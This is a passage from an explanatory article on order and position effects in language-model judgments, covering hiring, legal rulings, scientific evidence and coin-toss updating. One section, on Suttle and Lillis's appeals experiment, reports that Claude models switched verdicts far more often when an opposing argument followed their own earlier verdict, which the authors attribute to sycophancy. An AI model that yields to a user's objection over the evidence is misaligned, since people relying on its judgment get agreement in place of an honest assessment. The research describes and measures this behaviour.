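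Llama 3 8B, one of the models in the colour experiment, was among the five that failed Kireyev's screen for position-locking. It rarely chose any hotel but the first, but when it did, it tended to choose a cheaper one, at both temperatures. This suggests that it had at least a weak preference for lower prices, which position usually overrode, while Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B showed no sign of such a preference. Kireyev found this by varying the prices, which is a useful alternative to raising the temperature because it can measure the position effect in dollars. If a model chooses the second hotel only when it is at least $100 cheaper, the position effect is equivalent to a $100 difference in price. The other 23 models passed the screen, and the choices of GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were among those that followed price most closely.

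### Choosing between people

An order effect can look like a social bias. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o mini who was smarter, a son who builds Lego castles or a daughter who designs Lego gardens. They ran each order once, and both times the model named the child given as the first option. Someone who tried only one order might have reported a gender bias.

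Yin and colleagues measured the effects of position and gender by pairing men with women. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman about 55% of the time. Position also had the larger overall effect in the other two models. Among the twelve combinations of model and résumé quality, gender had the larger effect only when Claude 3 Haiku compared the best résumés. It chose the woman 71% of the time and the first candidate 55% of the time.

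Part of this contrast arises because the strong lean toward the second candidate hides the gender preference. With good résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman 41% of the time when she came first and 94% when she came second. In the two-number model, these rates correspond to a preference for the woman of q ≈ 1.17 and a lean toward the second place of about 1.55. Without the lean, the woman would be chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% from averaging the two rates. These figures are rough because they pool four professions. With weak résumés, GPT-4o-mini chose the second candidate practically every time and women got exactly half the choices, so these results can't show whether it had a gender bias.

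In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) tested 20 models at their default temperatures on 24 kinds of choice between a man and a woman. In half of them, the chosen person gained something, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and in the other half lost something, such as a job or a home. Each pair of documents appeared twice, with the gender labels swapped. When the outcome was favourable, models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time and the woman 56.4%, so position and gender mattered about equally. The position effect is much smaller than the one Yin and colleagues found, probably in part because they selected close pairs.

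The order analysis was an afterthought to a study of gender and ethnicity. Rozado describes swapping the labels but not the documents, so the better document could have come first more often by chance. With 600 pairs of documents, chance would typically move the share by 2 points at most, too little to explain a gap of 7.

The order effect was much weaker or absent when the outcome was unfavourable. This counts against the simplest explanation, that models tend to repeat the first name they read, because that tendency should affect layoffs as much as promotions. It also fits loosely with the reversal between good and poor résumés, although that experiment varied the quality of the résumés and this one varied the outcome.

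Forcing a choice between two people may also magnify a small preference. In Rozado's earlier study, *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, models favoured women in direct comparisons, but the gap between men and women was negligible when the models rated each résumé alone.

Rozado advises basing decisions on the average of several runs with the candidates in random order. Yin and colleagues object that random order only randomizes which candidate benefits from the model's lean toward one position, and that averaging produces a tie when the lean is strong. They recommend repeated runs at a higher temperature instead. The two proposals are similar, because a higher temperature only helps if the runs cover both orders. Averaging then recovers a preference unless the lean decides nearly every run. It did for the mediocre and weak résumés, so neither proposal would have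 worked for them.

### What happens when the evidence is weaker

If models rely on position mostly when the choice is close, its effect should grow as the evidence gets weaker. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, 2025) tested this on 7,609 questions in Italian. Five models chose between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, first with a passage that contained the answer and then without it. The models also compared pairs of long answers that people had rated (WebGPT), and pairs of replies from an online debating forum, where one reply in each pair had changed the original poster's mind. The table shows how often Gemma-3-12B, which almost always answered in the required format, picked the correct or preferred option. The last column is the lean b calculated from those rates.

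| Material | Better option first | Better option second | Lean b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with passage | 91.8% | 90.7% | 0.07 |
| Question without passage | 69.5% | 66.2% | 0.08 |
| Rated long answers | 73.6% | 56.3% | 0.39 |
| Forum replies | 30.2% | 82.3% | −1.19 |

Labruna and colleagues conclude that models rely on position when they are uncertain. A growing gap between the two orders doesn't establish this, because a constant lean also produces a larger gap when the content preference is small. For Gemma, removing the passage tripled the gap, from about 1 point to 3, but left the lean almost unchanged. The other models give the conclusion some support. Without the passage, the lean of Gemini 1.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.36, and those of Gemini 2 and Phi-4 changed from a slight lean towards the first answer to a stronger one towards the second. All these estimates are rough because they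 pool easy and hard questions.

In another version, both answers were wrong and irrelevant to the question. Llama-3.1-8B then failed to give a usable answer about 1,900 times in each order, although the instructions told it to choose even if neither option seemed correct. Labruna and colleagues suggest adding a "neither" option, so that a model with no basis for a choice can select that instead of picking an answer by its position.

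The forum replies produced the largest effect for Gemma, and all five models leaned toward the second reply. Uncertainty cannot explain why they all leaned the same way. Labruna and colleagues suggest that the models learned from online discussions in which the stronger argument often comes later, as an answer to a weaker one. If so, the models were treating the second reply as a rebuttal, even though the experimenters had set the order.

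## Court cases: evidence order, early questions and skilled advocates

A criminal case, like an online debate, has two sides, and a reader may take the second side presented as a reply to the first. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2. They used simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, which Wojciechowski and colleagues had already used in an experiment on people.

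Each case opens with the charges, followed by two blocks of evidence, one suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The experimenters varied the order of the blocks and asked for either one rating after both blocks or a rating after each. The scale ran from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty), and the model had to reply with only the number. Each model gave 720 final ratings at temperature 1, each in a separate session. The human figures come from 120 people in Poland, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal training, who gave 715 final ratings.

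| Judge | Ratings asked for | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

In every row the final rating is higher when the incriminating evidence comes last, a recency effect. When GPT-4o gave two ratings, reversing the blocks moved its average from the innocent half of the scale to the guilty half, as it did for people. GPT-5.2's gap of 0.23 is about a quarter of GPT-4o's and no larger than its own standard error. These raw averages are a little rough because random assignment gave each condition a slightly different mix of cases, some of which looked far worse for the defendant than others. When Bessis and colleagues accounted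 for differences between cases and combined the two procedures, GPT-5.2 showed a clear order effect.

They repeated the experiment at temperature 0.2 to check that the results did not depend on random variation. The average ratings for each combination of case, order and procedure correlated with the earlier ones at 0.996 for GPT-4o and 0.989 for GPT-5.2. This is weaker support than it seems, because the cases differ so much that the correlations would stay high even if the order effect had changed a lot.

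Reversing the blocks also changes each one's distance from the question at the end of the prompt. Bessis and colleagues suggest using filler text to separate the effect of order from that of distance, and tests of position that use scientific evidence address the problem one item at a time. Because there is no correct rating to compare the answers with, the gap shows that order affected the ratings but not which order gave better ones.

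Three changes to the instructions did little to help. One told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, another to take its time and reason carefully, and a third to be ready to justify its rating from details of the case. Asking for careful reasoning cut GPT-4o's gap by 0.32 points, about a fifth, but had no reliable effect on GPT-5.2's. Asking the model to be ready to justify its rating roughly doubled GPT-5.2's gap, adding 0.39 points. Under all three instructions, the model still had to answer with only a number, so it could not write out its reasoning. Bessis and colleagues left out step-by-step reasoning because it would have overlapped with the early rating they were studying.

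### What an early question adds

An investigator who writes "probably guilty" in the file on Monday and reads the alibi on Tuesday has the same evidence as one who reads everything before writing anything. The note should add 0 decibans to the total because it contains nothing that the investigator didn't already know. The second neighbour in the dented car example likewise only repeated what the first had told him.

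For a language model, an early question also changes the input, because the model's answer becomes part of the text it reads next. In the two-rating procedure, the second block of evidence therefore comes after a question about guilt, the model's rating and a new turn in the conversation. The evidence is the same as in the one-rating procedure, but it is presented differently.

People who gave an early rating moved further toward whatever they read last. Their final ratings fell by 0.54 points when the exonerating evidence came second and rose by 0.39 when the incriminating evidence did. GPT-4o's ratings rose in both cases, by 0.70 and 1.27 points respectively. Bessis and colleagues call this a measurement bias because asking twice made the defendant look guiltier. GPT-5.2's ratings barely changed when the exonerating evidence came second and rose by 0.33 when the incriminating evidence did.

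Anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls later ones toward it, can't be the whole explanation. A model that has read only the exonerating evidence should give a low first rating, which would then pull the final rating down. GPT-4o's final rating rose by 1.27 points in this condition. Bessis and colleagues suggest replacing the early question with one unrelated to guilt. If the ratings still rose, the extra exchange would be responsible, and if they did not, the cause would be the early judgment of guilt.

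Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, varied only whether a model acting as judge could see its own earlier verdict. The model first decided an appeal using the facts and the legal question, without arguments from either side. It then read an argument for the opposite result, either in a new request or as the next message in a conversation that included its first verdict. The table shows how often five of the 20 model set-ups switched sides.

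| Judge | Earlier verdict hidden | Earlier verdict shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger thinking budget | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger thinking budget | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 74% | 46% |

Having already given a verdict made the GPT and DeepSeek models harder to sway, as Suttle and Lillis had expected, but it made the Claude models much easier to sway. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, the tendency of models trained to be helpful to agree with the user. That seems plausible, because an argument against a verdict the model has just given reads like the user's objection, while in a fresh request the same argument is one side's case. A workflow that asks for a preliminary view and then invites replies could therefore have opposite effects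 on different models.

Material about other items can also affect a verdict. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment by Temkit in which earlier positive or negative turns in a conversation shifted 12 models' judgments of an unchanged item, most when the models were unsure about it. It also cites a study in which the judge gave documents lower relevance scores if it had just read highly relevant ones. In the paper's own experiment, the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes had opposite effects on a new decision.

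Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, study whether the timing of the question influences order effects in language models as it does in people. They report that many models diverge from people and that newer models show stronger position biases than their predecessors.

If models completely reversed Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions for short, simple tasks, they would favor later evidence when asked one final question and earlier evidence when asked repeatedly. On the Polish cases, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 instead favored later evidence under both procedures, as people did, though the newer GPT-5.2 did so less strongly. The two findings can both be right, since Bessis and colleagues compared only two models from one company on one kind of material. But together they rule out any simple expectation that order effects will fade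 with each new generation of models.

### Does the better advocate win?

In the Polish cases, only the arrangement of the evidence changed. In a real court, the parties also choose what to argue and how. Suttle and Lillis's main experiment tested how much a verdict depends on who argues the case.

The researchers used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one appeal judge had dissented in each case, which they treated as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which differ in ability, served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. A judge model then received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party, written by two different advocates, and named the party that should win. The researchers assigned the advocates'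 sides at random, so each advocate would win about half the time if the arguments made no difference.

Across 20 judge configurations with different models and reasoning settings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, won from 63% to over 90% of cases against GPT-4o, the weakest, depending on the judge.

The lower end of the average range is closer to chance than it looks, because a judge that ignored the arguments would score about 54% on this measure. For each judge and each pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis count the advocate that won more often as the stronger. Each pair met about 100 times before a judge under each set of instructions, and in 100 coin tosses the side that comes up more often leads by about 54 to 46 on average. All the judges still responded to the advocates more than chance would explain.

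The averages also combine cases that were easy for the judge with close ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases, whoever was arguing. An advocate's skill probably had little influence in many of those 13 and much more in the other cases, but the average doesn't show how much.

### Better argument or better evidence

A good legal argument may point out a precedent that the judge had overlooked, or show that a statute doesn't cover the facts. Both are part of the evidence content because they bear on the correct verdict. They should sway a judge, and Suttle says in The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* that there would otherwise be no point in letting the parties argue. But the stronger advocate may also win through confident phrasing or a neater layout, which carry no evidence. Replacing one advocate with another therefore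 changes both content and presentation, unlike reordering two statements, which changes only the presentation.

The results would be easier to interpret if the correct ruling in each case were known. Suppose two judges each hear many cases with clear answers, and the better advocate argues the right side in half of them.

| | Correct when the better advocate is right | Correct when the better advocate is wrong | Correct overall | Better advocate wins |
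|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 95% | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Judge 2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Two hypothetical judges could each side with the better advocate 60% of the time. The first usually finds the right answer but is less accurate when a skilled advocate argues against that answer. The second responds only to the advocates' skill. The split appeals have no agreed answer, so the figures of 58% to 71% can't show which of them a real judge resembles.

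Suttle and Lillis also tested in other ways whether content influenced the judges. In half of the trials, the advocates had a summary of the arguments that the parties had actually made in court. If content influenced the judges, this should have helped weaker advocates catch up. The stronger advocate's advantage shrank before 14 of the 20 judges, but the differences were small and never statistically significant. In a more direct test, an advocate argued against a copy of itself, and only one of the two had the court arguments. The copy with the arguments won more often in all eight match-ups, winning 56 to 68% of the time when the advocate was GPT-4o and 51 to 59% when it was GPT-5.1. GPT-4o's larger gain fits the idea that it had been missing substantive points.

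The results by country support the same conclusion. Models probably know American law better than Irish law, so they should be better at telling good American legal arguments from bad ones. In 34 of 40 comparisons, the stronger advocate had a larger advantage in the American cases than in the Irish ones. But there were only five cases from each country, so peculiarities of individual cases could explain much of this difference.

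Human ratings only partly matched those of the judge models. Two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. Both graduates rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the judge models did, but neither rated GPT-4o lowest, as the judge models consistently did. The judge models may therefore respond to features that lawyers do not value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, little better than chance, so their ratings are a poor standard for assessing the models' ratings.

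As judges, Qwen models favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Arguments based mainly on the wording of the law did better than those based on its purpose, but this may only be because advocates turn to a law's purpose when its wording is against them.

**Reversing the parties.** Suttle and Lillis also repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. Between 11% and 58% of rulings changed, depending on the judge. Seven of the 20 configurations leaned significantly, two toward the party presented first and five toward the second.

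To check whether these changes were more than noise between repeated runs, they compared them with how often each judge gave its usual answer when it had no arguments to read. GPT-5.1 at low reasoning effort gave its usual answer 89% of the time, and 14% of its rulings changed when the order did. Two runs disagree when only one of them departs from the usual answer, so if each run had an 11% chance of departing in every case, two runs would disagree 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or about 20%, of the time. If the departures were concentrated in a few cases, the disagreement rate would be lower, down to 11%. The 14% could therefore be noise, and so could Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11%.

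Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger thinking budget, is different. It gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two runs of the same prompt should disagree at most 6% of the time, yet reversing the parties changed 18% of its rulings. The comparison is imperfect because one set of prompts contained arguments and the other didn't. Running the same prompt twice, arguments included, would show how often the rulings change by chance.

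The order test also helps explain why some small models seemed hard to persuade. Stronger advocates won only about 58 or 59% of the time before GPT-5-nano at minimal reasoning effort, among the lowest figures for any judge. But reversing the order of the parties changed 58% of its rulings, and a one-sided argument in a fresh request reversed its verdict 82% of the time. Suttle and Lillis conclude that such models have trouble telling strong arguments from weak ones. When both sides argue, the two arguments largely cancel out, so chance or position determines the ruling.

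### When the law settles the answer

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago reached a very different result in *Silicon Formalism*, where the law did supply a correct answer. They repeated an experiment first run on 61 American federal judges about which state's law should apply after a road accident. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a passenger was hurt while getting a lift from a friend. The experimenters varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might tell the court to use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a standard might tell it to weigh each state's connections to the dispute and use the law of the state with the closest connection.

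This design tests both sensitivity and invariance. Moving the accident to another state can change the legally correct answer, but making the injured person more likeable should not. The Czech magazine Computertrends reports that GPT-5 chose the legally correct law every time and did not favour the more sympathetic party. The federal judges followed the law in 52% of cases and did not favour the sympathetic party either.

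| Judge | Legally correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

With two states to choose from, a model would be right about half the time if it guessed at random, or if it always named the same state and each state was the right answer equally often. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout are therefore no evidence that they applied the law. The judges' 52% is harder to interpret. Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but they also suggest that judges may depart from strict law to avoid a bad result, and a standard gives judges some discretion. The results also call for caution because GPT-5's training data may have included the original experiment, and all the test questions were variations on one problem.

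Clear law could explain much of the contrast with the split appeals. In the two-number model from the swap test, an advocate's skill can take the place of position. Suppose the better advocate raises a party's chance of winning an even case from 50% to 70%, which adds about 0.85 to the log-odds. If the other side had the better advocate, the chance would be 30%, so the difference is 40 percentage points. If the law is so clear that the judge would rule correctly 98% of the time without any advocates, the same skill raises this to about 99% on the right side and lowers it to about 95% on the wrong side, a difference of about 4 points. A judge could therefore be just as open to skilled advocacy in both kinds of case, even if it changes very few rulings when the law is clear.

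The experiments also varied different things. Suttle and Lillis changed the legal arguments, which a judge is supposed to consider, while Posner and Saran changed how likeable the parties were, which a judge is supposed to disregard. A model might ignore sympathy in a hard case too. Posner and Saran's earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2025), gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. Law students had reacted the same way, whereas sympathy had influenced professional judges. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt GPT-4o into deciding more like the professionals.

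In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner suggests that models learn from published opinions, which justify decisions by legal rules, and don't see what else may have moved the judge. This would explain why a model asked to rule as a court pays so little attention to sympathy. Models asked to play jurors behave differently. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave simulated jurors different personal profiles and had them read emotional statements from defendants. Their early impressions tended to persist, the statements could help or harm the defendant, and the verdicts partly followed the jurors' ideology and their affinity with the defendant. Some of this may be role-play, since the profiles prompted the models to act like particular people.

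A combined experiment could show how much of the contrast comes from clear law and how much from the kind of influence tested. Researchers would have two advocates argue the road accident problem, with the better one arguing for the wrong state, and would vary how sympathetic the parties are in the split appeals. If GPT-5 still chose the right state every time, that would be much stronger evidence that it resists persuasion than its current perfect score.

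## Biology experiments and coin tosses: how much each item counts

A finished experiment can supply the correct answer that the split appeals lacked. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a benchmark, EDB-Bio, in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They hide a real biological result and write down the hypothesis it tested. A model reads up to 16 other real results and gives a probability that the hidden one supports the hypothesis.

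The benchmark has about 96,000 hypotheses of three kinds: that a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a cancer cell line, that a cancer cell line needs a certain gene to grow, or that a genetic variant is associated with a higher or lower value of some human trait. Half of each kind are true. The results come in random order, and some are irrelevant to the hypothesis.

In one item, the hypothesis is that the melanoma drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in SNU-1, a line of cancer cells from the digestive tract. The hidden result counts as support if it shows a statistically significant rise of more than about 41%. The model reads six results. In the first, encorafenib lowered the gene's activity by 28% in lung cells, and in the second, the drug raised it by 45% in skin cells. In one of the other four, a different drug had no effect in SNU-1, and the remaining three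 concern unrelated drugs and cells. The hidden result supported the hypothesis.

Suppose a model puts the probability at 40% after the lung result and at 55% once it has the skin result as well. (The results are real, but these two probabilities are invented.) Its odds have gone from 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 to 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22, so the weight it gave to the skin result is

10 × log₁₀(1.22/0.67) ≈ 2.6 decibans

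The same weight would raise a model's probability from 80% to 88%. To collect such pairs of probabilities, Igoe and colleagues gave each model the same 768 items 17 times, first with no results, then with one, and so on up to 16. Each probability came from a separate request, so the model never saw its earlier answers, unlike the models that gave two ratings in the Polish cases.

### Right direction, wrong scale

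In every model, supporting results raised the probability on average and contradicting results lowered it, while inconclusive results had a small effect.

The models also tend to give true hypotheses higher numbers than false ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true hypothesis got a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.737.

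The Brier score also takes account of the stated probabilities themselves. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true hypothesis and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the hypothesis is true and 0.81 if it is false. Someone who knew only that half the hypotheses are true could answer 50% every time and score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.288, both worse than 0.25 by more than sampling error can explain.

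A model can rank hypotheses well and still have a poor Brier score. A model that gave every true hypothesis 30% and every false one 10% would rank them perfectly, yet its Brier score would be (0.49 + 0.01)/2 = 0.25, no better than the constant forecast. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol likewise gave probabilities that were mostly too low.

Some of this may be unfair to the models. Only about one in ten of the drug and gene measurements in the original data shows a significant effect, so starting with a low probability is reasonable. The models weren't told that the experimenters had set the share of true hypotheses at half. The genetic associations come from a catalogue of positive findings, and there Opus 5 scored 0.202, clearly better than the constant forecast. But when Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from 50%, the probabilities became only modestly more accurate and the ranking got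 worse. A formula that rescaled the probabilities using known outcomes improved accuracy much more, lowering the Brier scores to 0.200 and 0.206 with almost no change in ranking.

### The size of the updates

An update can go in the right direction and still be too large. An increase of 3 decibans doubles the odds, so hypotheses that a model raises by 3 decibans should have about twice the odds of being true as hypotheses that started at the same probability and barely moved. Igoe and colleagues summarise this comparison as a slope, which is 1 if updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. All seven models had slopes below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 answering without reasoning, whose updates were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. Reordering the evidence might never reveal this error, just as it would not expose the clerk who counts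 every statement double.

Random variation between runs makes the overreaction look larger than it is. Each probability came from a single run, so some of the change between two readings was random, and random changes do not predict outcomes. However, one of the trained models described below gives the same answer every time, and its slope was still only 0.41.

Igoe and colleagues also compared the weights with how specialists in each field ranked the items' relevance. For the drug hypotheses, the specialists ranked results for the same drug in other cells first, then drugs with the same mechanism, other drugs in the same cells, a summary of the drug's effects across all genes, and unrelated results. Opus 5 gave the summary far more weight than its rank warranted, and all the models gave too little weight to drugs with the same mechanism. On the genetic data, all the models gave too much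 weight to findings about the same variant and a different trait, compared with findings about the same gene and the same trait.

The ranking may be partly at fault, as Igoe and colleagues acknowledge. One item applies the label "same mechanism" to belumosudil, which blocks the enzymes ROCK1 and ROCK2, and the malaria drug artesunate, which the database lists as a JAK/STAT inhibitor. The two drugs share only the broad category "inhibitor/antagonist". A model may be right to give such a result little weight.

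### What training repaired

Igoe and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3 on the task and called them Ibis0. One writes a probability at once, one reasons first, and the third, the classifier, has an output that produces a number directly instead of writing it as text. They trained the two that write on the Brier score and the classifier on a logarithmic score. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its actual probability. For the Brier score the proof is short. If a hypothesis is true with probability *q* and the forecast is *p*, the expected score is

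q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p = q.

Training lowered the Brier score from 0.334 for Qwen3 without reasoning to 0.193 for Ibis0 without reasoning, and to 0.177 for the classifier, which also had the best AUROC, 0.820. Ibis0 without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, close to the ideal. When classifiers were trained on two kinds of data and tested on the third, the better-scaled probabilities largely carried over, but the improvement in telling true hypotheses from false ones did not.

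A good score can also come from something other than the evidence. On the genetic hypotheses, the classifier gave the correct outcome an average probability of 73% before reading any results, and reading all 16 added only 5 points. On the hypotheses about genes that cancer cells need, it started near 50% and the results added 18 points. Igoe and colleagues attribute the high starting probability on the genetic hypotheses to variants that people tend to inherit together, which made some hypotheses guessable. The hidden result for 53% of the genetic test items had also appeared in the training data as evidence for another hypothesis, but removing these items changed the scores very little.

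### Moving one result through the list

To test the effect of order, Igoe and colleagues placed one relevant, supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten. The other nine results were neutral and always came in the same sequence. The table shows how many decibans higher the model's belief was when the supporting result came first than when it came in one of the three later places. A positive figure indicates primacy.

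| Model | First place minus later places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

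These effects are small. For a hypothesis near 50%, the classifier's lean shifts the probability by about 6 percentage points, and Opus 5's shifts it by about 1.5. GPT-5.6 Sol shows no lean on average, though opposite leans on different items could be cancelling each other out. As in the Polish cases, moving a result also changes how far it is from the final question, but here no opposing evidence moves the other way.

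For Ibis0 without reasoning, the result had as much influence in the last place as in the first, so comparing only those two places, instead of all four, would have missed the effect of position.

Order effects therefore remained after training. They shrank in the version that answers at once, changed direction in the version that reasons, and were largest in the classifier, which had the best Brier score. The scoring rule penalizes them only slightly. By the formula above, an error of 1 deciban in a forecast near 50% adds about 0.003 to the Brier score, while the classifier's advantage over the constant forecast is 0.073. Reasoning had a more consistent effect, lowering the order-effect figure by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and by 0.45 in Ibis0, where it turned a slight primacy effect into a slight recency effect.

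Another test paired a supporting result with an invented one that was identical except that the effect ran the other way. If each result has a fixed weight, the pair should move the model by the sum of their separate weights. Averaged over both orders, Qwen3 without reasoning missed this sum by 7.5 decibans and the classifier by 4.2, but the two versions of Ibis0 that write their answers missed it by only about 1. Opus 5 was off by 1.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.3. Some departure from the sum may be reasonable, because a reader who sees the same experiment reported with opposite outcomes could start to doubt both reports.

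### Equal estimates, unequal weight

Coin tosses determine exactly how much each result should count, whereas the biology data do not. If all possible biases of a coin are equally likely beforehand, an ideal observer who has seen *k* heads in *n* tosses gives the next toss a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) of landing heads. An observer who has seen 4 heads in 8 tosses and one who has seen 32 heads in 64 both answer 50%. If each then sees 16 new tosses with 12 heads, the first moves to 17/26, or 65%, but the second moves only to 45/82, or 55%, because the second started with eight times as much evidence.

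In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) used coin tosses to test whether the form of the evidence changes its weight. A model read either a record listing each of 64 tosses or a summary giving the number of heads and tails. Both contain the same information about the coin. The researchers picked cases in which the model's estimates after the record and after the summary agreed to within 2 percentage points, then added the same 16 new tosses to each. In four of six open models, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike.

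The weight of the old evidence is expressed as the number of new tosses that would have the same influence. Suppose a 10-point change in the share of heads in the old evidence moves the final estimate by 4 points, and a 10-point change in the share among the 16 new tosses moves it by 2. The old evidence then has twice the influence of the new tosses, so it counts as much as 32 new tosses. An ideal observer would give a record of 64 old tosses the same weight as 64 new ones.

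Li and colleagues asked models either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or for the probability that the next toss lands heads. An ideal observer would give the same figure for both. The table shows how much 64 tosses counted in four of the nine open models.

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
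| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Whether Qwen3-32B weighs the record and the summary equally thus depends on the question. When it predicts the next 100 tosses, it gives the summary five times as much weight as the record. The largest of the nine models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

A line break can change how much a model counts new evidence. Li and colleagues wrote the 16 new tosses either on a new line or straight after the 64 old ones, and measured the probability that the model would write heads next. An ideal observer's answer would rise by about 2 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of heads among the new tosses. With all the tosses on the same line, Llama-3.1-8B's answer did not change, and Qwen3-8B's rose by 0.8 points. Qwen3.8-27B's rose by 1.8 points, which is about right,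 although Li and colleagues say that this model almost ignored the new tosses too. When the new tosses were on a new line, Qwen3.8-27B overreacted to them, as if there had been only about 21 old tosses instead of 64.

Reasoning largely removed the difference between the summary and the record. When Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and worked from the total. The 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either form. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64 tosses, though Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users cannot switch off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

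Li and colleagues conclude that the models estimate the weight of the evidence afresh each time they reread the text, rather than keeping a running count. This would explain why layout and wording matter so much, and why writing out the counts helps. It also matters for assistants that save space by replacing a long conversation with a summary. An assistant may give the same answer from the summary as from the full conversation, but respond differently to the next piece of information.

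### Counting one source several times

A report that only repeats another, like the second neighbour's in the dented car example, should add no weight. But many reports from a shared source lie between a pure copy and an independent observation. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, worked out exactly how much such reports should count.

In the test, a hidden fact is either true or false, and two sources each issue three reports about it. Each report is correct with probability 0.65, so one report is worth 2.7 decibans. A number called the dependence sets how strongly errors by the same source are correlated. At 0 the errors are independent, and at 1 the three reports are copies. The table gives the combined weight of three agreeing reports from one source and the probability they produce from even odds.

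| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Decibans | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 8.1 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 4.6 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 3.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.7 | 65% |

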